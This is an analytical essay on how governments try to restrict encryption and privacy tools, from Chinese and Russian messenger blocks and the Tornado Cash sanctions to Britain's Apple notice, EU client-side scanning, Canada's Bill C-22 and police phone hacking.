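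Yuyu Chen and David Yang studied people who had not had a service taken away from them. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), they gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites. When the researchers paid some students to answer quizzes about such news for a few months, those students kept reading it after the payments ended. The main obstacle had therefore been that most students did not know what the blocked sites offered, rather than price or difficulty.

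Both studies are about news and social media rather than private messages, and Beijing students are not typical of China as a whole. Still, the studies suggest that a block works best on people who never used the service. By the time China blocked WhatsApp in 2017, nearly everyone there already used WeChat, a domestic messenger without end-to-end encryption. Russia blocked WhatsApp and Telegram when tens of millions of people depended on them, so more users there will probably turn to VPNs.

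The difficulty of finding a VPN also affects whether people use one. Apple told American senators that it had removed 674 VPN apps from its Chinese store in 2017, and it removed 25 from its Russian store in July 2024. iPhone owners in either country have few other places to get apps. Even in Chen and Yang's experiment, where the researchers gave students a VPN, half of them didn't use it.

### What removal from an app store does

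In April 2024, Apple removed WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram from its Chinese app store on the orders of China's internet regulator. In the 1990s, no company controlled foreigners' access to PGP in this way. A company can also withdraw part of a product from a country, as Apple did with an encryption feature in Britain in 2025.

The best recent test of removal is the messaging app Max. Apple removed it from its store in early June 2026, saying it was complying with sanctions but not specifying which ones. iPhone users also stopped receiving alerts for new messages, so Max advised them to open the app from time to time. A Russian minister said more than 20 million users were affected. Google removed the app in July, a week after the European Union sanctioned the company behind it, according to Радіо Свобода's *Застосунки російських соцмережі VK та месенджера Max видалили з Google Play*.

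Max's daily audience was 68.6 million in May and about 69 million in June. When the app was removed from app stores, the state newspaper Российская газета reported in *MAX и VK удалили из магазинов приложений* (2026) that copies already on phones worked as before, and that only people who wanted to download the app had a problem. Android owners could get it from several other stores.

One month is too short to show much, because phones wear out and an app that can't receive updates gradually stops working well. Max also had government support, including a law that put it on every new phone. A small foreign messenger removed from both stores would have no such help. Removal probably has little effect on an app's existing users for a while but greatly reduces the number of new ones, which makes it closer to a delay than a ban.

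### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

In August 2022 the United States sanctioned Tornado Cash, an Ethereum program that hides who paid whom. The sanctions are the closest modern equivalent to an attempt to recall published software. A user deposits a fixed sum, such as 1 ether, into a pool of identical deposits and later withdraws the same sum to a new address. If the pool holds 1,000 deposits, an observer can tell only that a withdrawal came from one of them. Since 2020 the program has had no operator who could shut it down.

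*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used Ethereum's public records from January 2020 to December 2023 to compare activity before and after the announcement. The news seems to have come as a surprise, since the price of the project's own token was rising until the day before and then fell by 60% within days.

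| Weekly average | Before the sanctions | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New addresses making withdrawals | 439 | 163 | −63% |

The United States could not switch the program off, but it cut the program's traffic by about three-quarters. The study cannot show that fear of the sanctions caused the whole drop. The project's main websites also went offline, which removed the easiest way to use it, and some large cryptocurrency exchanges refused payments connected with it. Dutch police arrested one of the developers two days after the announcement. GitHub, where programmers publish most open-source code, took down the source code and restored it in September, after the Treasury explained that Americans could still publish it.

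The amount held in most of the pools recovered, although use of the program did not. People withdrew a lot of money at first, then slowly deposited more. On average, the pools for 0.1, 1 and 10 ether held more after the sanctions than before, and only the pool for 100 ether held less. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that the program still works as a privacy tool. The comparison slightly overstates the recovery, because the earlier average includes 2020, when the pools were new. Deposits left in the pools also provide less cover than the study's measure suggests if the same few people made many of them.

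### What the intermediaries did

Ethereum records payments in batches called blocks. Specialist firms called builders assemble the blocks, and proposers, whom the system picks at random, choose which one to add. Any builder or proposer could leave out payments to Tornado Cash. For the first year, most large builders did not leave them out, and the share of blocks containing them rose.

That changed in August 2023, when a federal court ruled that the sanctions were lawful. By the end of the month, builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped including Tornado Cash payments. Nearly all the payments that large builders still accepted then went through one firm, Titan Builder, which had made about 11% of Ethereum's blocks that year. The payments continued because one willing builder is enough to include them. However, an earlier study had found that the sanctions delayed some payments by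 seconds.

The largest proposers accepted such blocks throughout, while some smaller ones never did. Those who accepted them were not doing it for money, since blocks with Tornado Cash payments earned 12% to 23% less in priority fees, depending on the method of calculation. Brownworth and colleagues infer that the motive was philosophical, though proposers may also have thought the sanctions did not apply to them. The researchers consider the system's resistance to censorship fragile because so much of it depended on one firm.

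The Treasury lost in an appeals court in November 2024 and lifted the sanctions the following March.

### North Korean hackers and everyone else

The Treasury was targeting a determined user. Ledger Insights' *NY Fed paper* reports that, according to the Treasury, criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash, including at least $455 million stolen for North Korea. By those figures, North Korea accounted for about 6.5% of the laundering. Blockchain analysts have pointed out that $7 billion is roughly the total amount that had ever passed through the program, including lawful transactions.

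Ethereum's records contain addresses rather than names or nationalities, so the data in the New York Fed study don't show whether a user was a hacker or someone who wanted to keep a salary private, or even whether the user was breaking the law. The sanctions bound only Americans and people in the United States, so a user in Brazil could generally continue legally. The three-quarters who left were presumably those with the most to lose from prosecution or the least need for secrecy.

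Their departure may still have hindered the hackers. Someone hiding $100 million needs the pool for large sums and needs other people to be using it, but that was the only pool that stayed below its earlier level. As in Zimmermann's envelope analogy, those who remain are easier to notice, and investigators have fewer payments to examine.

American sanctions on Tornado Cash did not stop North Korea from using it. United Nations sanctions monitors reported that in March 2024, while the sanctions were in force, North Korean hackers sent $147.5 million stolen from a cryptocurrency exchange through the service.

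## What the record implies for current proposals

Governments have largely stopped arguing about key length. Britain, the European Union and Canada now want companies to keep or build a way to read, or at least check, what their customers store and send. Their measures apply to services that millions of people already use and that are supposed to keep running.

The effect of each measure depends on whom it binds, what alternatives determined users have, and how many suspects would stay on the service anyway. It also matters who else loses protection and whether a later government could reverse the change. The table shows the status of each measure at the start of December 2026.

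| Measure | Status | Whom it binds | Effect on end-to-end encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| British notice to Apple | Confirmed in November; hearing on its legality due in the first half of 2027 | Apple, reportedly for British users only | Apple withdrew an optional feature in Britain |
| EU regulation on child abuse material | In negotiation, with talks due on 8 December | Online services, though scanning would mostly be voluntary | Provisionally excluded, but a new draft weakens the exclusion |
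| Canada's Bill C-22 | Passed by the Senate on 3 December and sent back to the House of Commons | Telecoms, messaging, software and cloud companies | Disputed |
| US STOP CSAM Act | Approved by a Senate committee in June 2025 | Online platforms | Courts could treat it as evidence against a company |
| Instagram's change | In effect since May 2026 | Nobody; Meta chose it | Meta removed an optional feature |

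### Britain's order to Apple

Apple normally holds the keys to most of the data its customers store in iCloud, its online storage service, so it can give police a suspect's photos or phone backup. A customer who turns on Advanced Data Protection (ADP) keeps those keys on his own devices instead, and Apple can no longer read the data. iPhone messages are end-to-end encrypted either way, but without ADP the usual iCloud backup includes a key to them.

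Section 253 of Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary give a company a "technical capability notice", which requires it to keep the technical means to help with investigations. The company is not allowed to reveal that it has received one. Newspapers reported in early 2025 that Apple had received such a notice, and Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection (ADP) from British customers that February. The notice's text is still secret, but Apple appears to have complied by withdrawing the feature, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026).

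The first notice reportedly covered users anywhere in the world, which angered the American government. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. The *Financial Times* reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new one in September. Liberty's *Why we're challenging the UK Government's attempts to break encryption* adds that this notice reportedly applied only to British users. (Liberty is a civil rights group with its own case against the government.)

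Three judges of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about secret surveillance, ruled on 19 November 2026 that the government could no longer refuse to say whether it had given Apple a notice. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). The judges have not yet considered whether the notice is lawful.

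After the ruling, a government spokesperson finally defended the notice in public. The spokesperson said that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, car or parcels, and that online data should be no different. Apple had helped the police for years, the spokesperson said, and the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". This is a better argument than the FBI had in the 1990s, because the government was asking to keep access it already had. Apple could read nearly all its customers' backups until it introduced ADP in late 2022.

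But ADP was optional, which limits what the police gain. Suppose 50 of 1,000 suspects with iPhones would have turned it on. The police could get the other 950 suspects' backups with or without the notice. The 50 would have sought out stronger protection in their settings, so they are the most likely to replace it. They can back up to a computer at home, or encrypt their files with a free program before uploading them. If 40 of them do, the police gain access to ten suspects' backups. Apple has not published how many people used ADP, so the real gain could be larger or smaller.

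The notice would be far more useful if Apple would otherwise have turned ADP on for everyone, because the police would then have lost most of the 1,000. Seen this way, the notice does what American officials hoped the export controls would do, which was to keep strong encryption out of the default settings for as long as possible.

GCHQ officials Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson have argued that publicity would not ruin such a scheme. Martin notes that they wrote in a 2018 essay that the details would probably come out anyway and that criminals would not simply switch services. If they were right, the Home Office had little reason to fight for almost two years to keep the notice secret. Every British customer could see that ADP was unavailable. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the judges as saying that "anyone with even a passing interest"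 knew of the order.

The law-abiding people who lose protection are British customers who had ADP or wanted it, such as journalists, lawyers and companies with trade secrets. The safety of their data now depends on Apple's servers and staff, because Apple has gone back to holding their keys, as it still does for every customer elsewhere who has not turned on ADP. The risk is familiar but real, since hackers have broken into companies' surveillance systems before. Liberty warns that once a back door exists, anyone with the right skills could open it, but this applies more to what the first notice may have demanded than to what Apple did, which created no new way in.

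The change would be easy to undo. Apple never removed ADP from other countries, and anoni.net's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) found that customers outside Britain could still turn it on two days after the ruling. If the tribunal rules against the government in 2027, Apple could offer it in Britain again, but nobody could recover data that a thief had copied in the meantime.

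### The European Union and scanning on the device

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse online, which opponents call "Chat Control". It would have allowed the authorities to order companies to search even end-to-end encrypted messages. Since companies cannot read those messages, the app on the user's phone would have to search them before encrypting them, a method called client-side scanning.

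To find known images, the app computes a short fingerprint of each picture that is designed to stay much the same if someone crops or resizes the picture. It compares this with a list of fingerprints from images that investigators have already confirmed as illegal. If one matches, the app sends a report. Otherwise it encrypts the picture and sends it as usual.

Client-side scanning does not require anyone to shorten a key or store a copy of it, so most of the objections to key escrow do not apply. The difficulty is that users cannot tell from a list of fingerprints what the app is scanning for, and whoever controls the list could add a political cartoon. In 2021, researchers including Diffie, Rivest, Bellovin and Blaze argued that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across everyone's devices.

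Known images are also the easiest case. Some governments want companies to look for new images and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sex. There is no list to check these against, so software can only estimate what is abusive. Suppose Europeans send a billion pictures a day and the software wrongly flags one innocent picture in 10,000. People would then have to review 100,000 false reports a day, many of them family photographs.

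Rudl (2026) recounts in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the European Parliament and the member states' governments each rejected compulsory scanning of encrypted messages. They are now arguing mainly about messages that companies can already read. An interim regulation, renewed in July and valid until 3 April 2028, lets companies search these messages voluntarily, and Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo do so. Most governments want to make that permission permanent. The Parliament wants to limit searches to particular suspects and known material, and to require a judge's approval.

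By June the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out altogether. This became less certain on 1 December, when a French news site published a proposal from Ireland, which chairs the governments' side. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the proposal would drop the explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. Germany's bar association thinks companies could then scan messages on the device. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who has campaigned against the plans for years, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) that nearly 600 scientists have signed a letter opposing them.

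Supporters want a decision quickly. *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, told the Irish government that "children's safety online is at risk" without a decision. The charity says that matching known images works, is already in use and protects privacy. In a leaked German cable described in anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), the Commission's representative says that legal uncertainty stops some companies from searching widely, and Spain's representative says that campaigners had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. That finding is a good reason to make TikTok search its own site, but it has little to do with encryption.

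The best evidence for scanning is that many offenders stay on services that scan. Large American companies have openly searched for known images for more than a decade, yet the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects their reports in the United States, received about 20 million in 2024. The number of offenders must be much smaller, because many reports concern the same file and some concern people who forwarded an image in disgust. But most of the senders are unlikely to have taken care to avoid detection. This evidence bears more directly on the question of the 900 suspects than anything from the 1990s.

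People may not behave the same way with an app they had chosen for its privacy. When scanning is voluntary, an offender who knows which companies scan can pick one that doesn't, or put his pictures in an encrypted archive before attaching them, which changes their fingerprints completely. If the law made scanning compulsory, he could use a version of an open-source app with the scanner removed. The people still being scanned would include careless offenders and nearly everyone else in the EU.

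Scanning would also be harder to undo than Apple's withdrawal of ADP. A later law could order companies to remove the scanner, but while it was on every phone, any government could demand that they add to the list of material it searches for. A company that has never built a scanner can respond to such a demand by saying it doesn't have one.

In June 2025 the Commission published a separate plan for police access to data in general. It promised a "technology roadmap" on encryption for 2026, which would look for ways to give police access without weakening security. It also wants Europol to have better tools for decrypting seized data from 2030. A roadmap places no duty on any company, and until this one includes a specific method, nobody can evaluate it the way critics evaluated Levy and Robinson's idea.

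### Canada's Bill C-22

Canada's government introduced its Lawful Access Act, Bill C-22, in March 2026. Part 2 would require "core" providers to have the technical means to answer lawful requests for information. The public safety minister could order other companies to develop particular capabilities if the Intelligence Commissioner approves. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawful Access Act, 2026 (Bill C-22) including cybersecurity regulation passed third reading* lists telephone, internet, messaging, software and cloud companies among those affected.

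One supporter told parliamentarians, in a speech published by openparliament.ca, that a provider may be "not unwilling but unable" to comply with a court order because it never built the equipment. The speaker said that investigations had gone cold for this reason alone, and that Britain, the United States, Australia and New Zealand all have laws requiring such equipment. The argument is strong for ordinary telephone companies, whose networks can carry out wiretaps without weakening any encryption.

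The argument from American law is weaker for messaging apps. Senator Pierre Dalphond pointed out that the bill's clause on decryption follows the American wiretap law of 1994, and asked why Canada should expect less from Apple or Signal than the United States does. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa who opposes much of the bill, explains in *I Obviously Believe It Can* (2026) that the American law expressly leaves out electronic messaging services. Canada would be applying the wording to companies that Congress exempted.

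The government denies that it wants back doors, and the bill lets a company refuse any requirement that would create a "systemic vulnerability". But the definition of that term excludes risks that affect only people named in a warrant. Geist (2026) argues in *Three Fixes for Lawful Access* that this exclusion leaves room to order companies to build in access.

Under GCHQ's silent-member idea, the police would join only the chats of suspects under warrant, so the minister could say that nobody else was at risk. Apple or Signal could reply, as GCHQ's critics did, that every customer would have to install the altered app. The bill does not clearly settle who would be right, and a company might find out only by refusing an order.

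On 3 December Senator Yuen Pau Woo proposed an amendment that would have prevented the government from using Part 2 to make a company decrypt anything or weaken any protection. Senator Tony Dean argued both that the amendment would harm the police and that it was unnecessary because the bill did not touch end-to-end encryption. When Senator Paula Simons asked how both could be true, Dean replied, "I obviously believe it can." The Senate rejected the amendment by 49 votes to 13 and passed the bill by 58 to 6.

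The House of Commons must now consider the Senate's changes. The government opposes the most important one, which would require it to be satisfied that each obligation is "necessary and proportionate". Four police representatives had told the Senate committee that they opposed it too. The committee also tightened the definition of a systemic vulnerability, but Geist (2026) notes in *Doubling Down on Metadata* that the committee kept the exclusion for people under a warrant.

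Several companies say they would rather leave than comply. Signal has told committees in both houses that it would leave, and Windscribe, a Canadian VPN company, told senators it "would have no choice". Apple said that building a back door was "something Apple will never do", according to Geist's *No Compromise* (2026). Such threats are easy to make before a vote, but Apple did withdraw ADP from Britain.

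If Signal left Canada, the police would gain very little from its users there. Its source code is public, and determined users could probably get the app through a foreign app store account and connect with a VPN. Others would move to WhatsApp, which is also end-to-end encrypted, unless the government ordered it to build in access too. A Canadian law can therefore take a private messenger away from less determined users without making their messages readable.

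The police may not expect to read many more messages. *Is Compromise on Encryption Possible?* (Geist, 2026) reports that they think the encryption provisions add little to existing law. They care more about a part of the bill that would make companies keep metadata for up to six months. Metadata records who contacted whom, when and sometimes from where. Encryption usually does not hide it from the provider, so keeping it could help the police even against people who encrypt their messages well. Companies would also have to keep records on millions of people whom nobody suspects. Google told senators that this would create "attractive new attack surfaces", and the theft of call records from American carriers in 2024 supports that claim.

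Parliament could repeal the law, and companies could delete the records. Companies that had left might not return.

### The United States and Instagram

The United States has no law that requires messaging apps to be able to decrypt their users' messages. The STOP CSAM Act would affect these apps indirectly, by letting victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly host images of the abuse. A company would not be liable merely because it used end-to-end encryption, but a court could consider the encryption as evidence. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in June 2025. If it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

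The bill's supporters can fairly say that victims have little chance of compensation now, and that the bill does not order anyone to weaken encryption. Critics fear that lawyers would advise companies to drop end-to-end encryption to avoid lawsuits. The bill would then affect companies with money to lose but have little effect on a volunteer project abroad. Its effects would also be hard to measure, because a company that dropped encryption for fear of a lawsuit could say it had done so for business reasons.

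A company can easily make such a change without any order, as Meta did with Instagram. Meta had let Instagram users turn on end-to-end encryption for individual chats. In May 2026 it removed the option, saying that very few people had used it and that anyone who wanted encryption could use WhatsApp, which Meta also owns. Meta can now read these messages, search them for abuse and give them to police who have a warrant.

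Most users had not been using the feature they lost. As with ADP, those who had turned it on were probably the people most willing to switch services, and Meta itself pointed them to an alternative. Police therefore gained few messages from determined users. Meta also avoided the harder decision of whether to encrypt all Instagram messages by default, which would have hidden far more from police. It could bring the option back at any time.

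### What carries over from the 1990s

Determined users can still get encryption software from other countries. Neither Britain nor Canada could shut down a program written by volunteers abroad. The EU is a bigger market, but French and German users can also download software from outside it.

Companies also still resist rules that might make customers stop trusting them, and the American government still takes their side when it thinks American interests are at stake. In the 1990s American companies fought their own government over foreign sales. In 2025 the American government objected to a British order on an American company, and Britain reportedly gave up its claim to the data of people in other countries, a large concession that no court required.

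The comparison with the 1990s fails in other ways because end-to-end encryption is now the default in most popular messaging apps. A government that wants to read those messages has to take protection away from people who are used to it. The Russian and Chinese blocks suggest that people try harder to keep a service they already use than to get one they have never had. ADP and Instagram's encrypted chats are exceptions. Both were optional and most customers had never turned them on, so the 1990s are a better guide to those two cases than to an order against WhatsApp.

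A few companies now also control how most people get their software, so a government can pressure the app stores, an option the NSA did not have against PGP.

Maintaining two versions is also cheaper now, since Apple can switch a feature off in one country and leave it on elsewhere. A national order therefore does less harm to foreigners than the export rules did to Americans, who often got the weaker version too. Obeying also costs the company less, so it has less reason to fight. American firms lobbied for years against the export controls, which affected about half their sales. Britain is a much smaller part of Apple's business, although Apple has gone to court twice over British orders.

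However, an order that applies in one country can also affect people elsewhere. When a French customer with Apple's Advanced Data Protection messages someone in London, the privacy of their conversation also depends on what the Londoner's backup contains. Lotus Notes users had the same problem when Americans and foreigners wrote to each other.

### Hacking individual phones

Steven Bellovin and Matt Blaze, who had helped defeat key escrow, argued with two colleagues in 2014 that police should break into suspects' devices instead. Every phone has flaws its maker has not found, and police with a warrant could use one to get in. No company would have to change its product, and people not under suspicion would keep their encryption.

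Police hacking of phones imposes no rules on anyone, and it works on determined users as well as careless ones, since a suspect who switches to a better app is still typing on the same phone. To avoid it, he would have to change phones or keep his phone so well updated that the police could not break in. Hacking is also expensive, which critics of mass surveillance regard as an advantage because it forces the police to choose their targets.

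Police object to hacking mainly because of the expense. Hacking a phone for each of the 486 American wiretaps that encryption defeated in 2025 would take about 60 times as many operations as the eight that Dutch police carried out in 2019. The United States has about 20 times as many people, so the rate per head would be about three times as high. That is a big increase, but not an absurd one for a country that already approves more than 1,700 wiretaps a year. The comparison leaves out suspects whom agents never tried to tap because they expected encryption, and the cost of each operation, which rises every time a phone maker improves its security.

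Hacking also has a danger that wiretaps do not. To keep using a flaw, the police or their suppliers must keep it secret from the manufacturer, so everyone with the same phone stays vulnerable. The worst known example involved a Windows hacking tool that the NSA had built. Unknown people stole and published it in April 2017, and the NSA could not recall it, just as the Customs Service could not recall PGP. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, attackers whom the American and British governments later linked to North Korea used the tool in a worm called WannaCry, which disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England.

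Companies sell similar hacking tools to governments, and some of those governments have used them against journalists and opposition politicians. In 2019 WhatsApp accused the Israeli company NSO Group of attacking about 1,400 phones belonging to WhatsApp users, and an American jury ordered NSO to pay damages in 2025. A warrant protects people only where judges are independent and refuse weak applications. Hacking can also give police access to everything on a phone, including years of photographs. It can let them change files too, so a defendant may reasonably ask how a court can trust what they found.

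Bellovin, Blaze and their colleagues wanted the police to report each flaw to the manufacturer as soon as they began to use it. They expected this to hinder the police less than it might seem, because a fix takes time to write and many people are slow to install it. The police could keep using the flaw for months against a suspect who ignored his updates. The most careful suspects would install the fix the day it came out, and the police would need another flaw to reach them.
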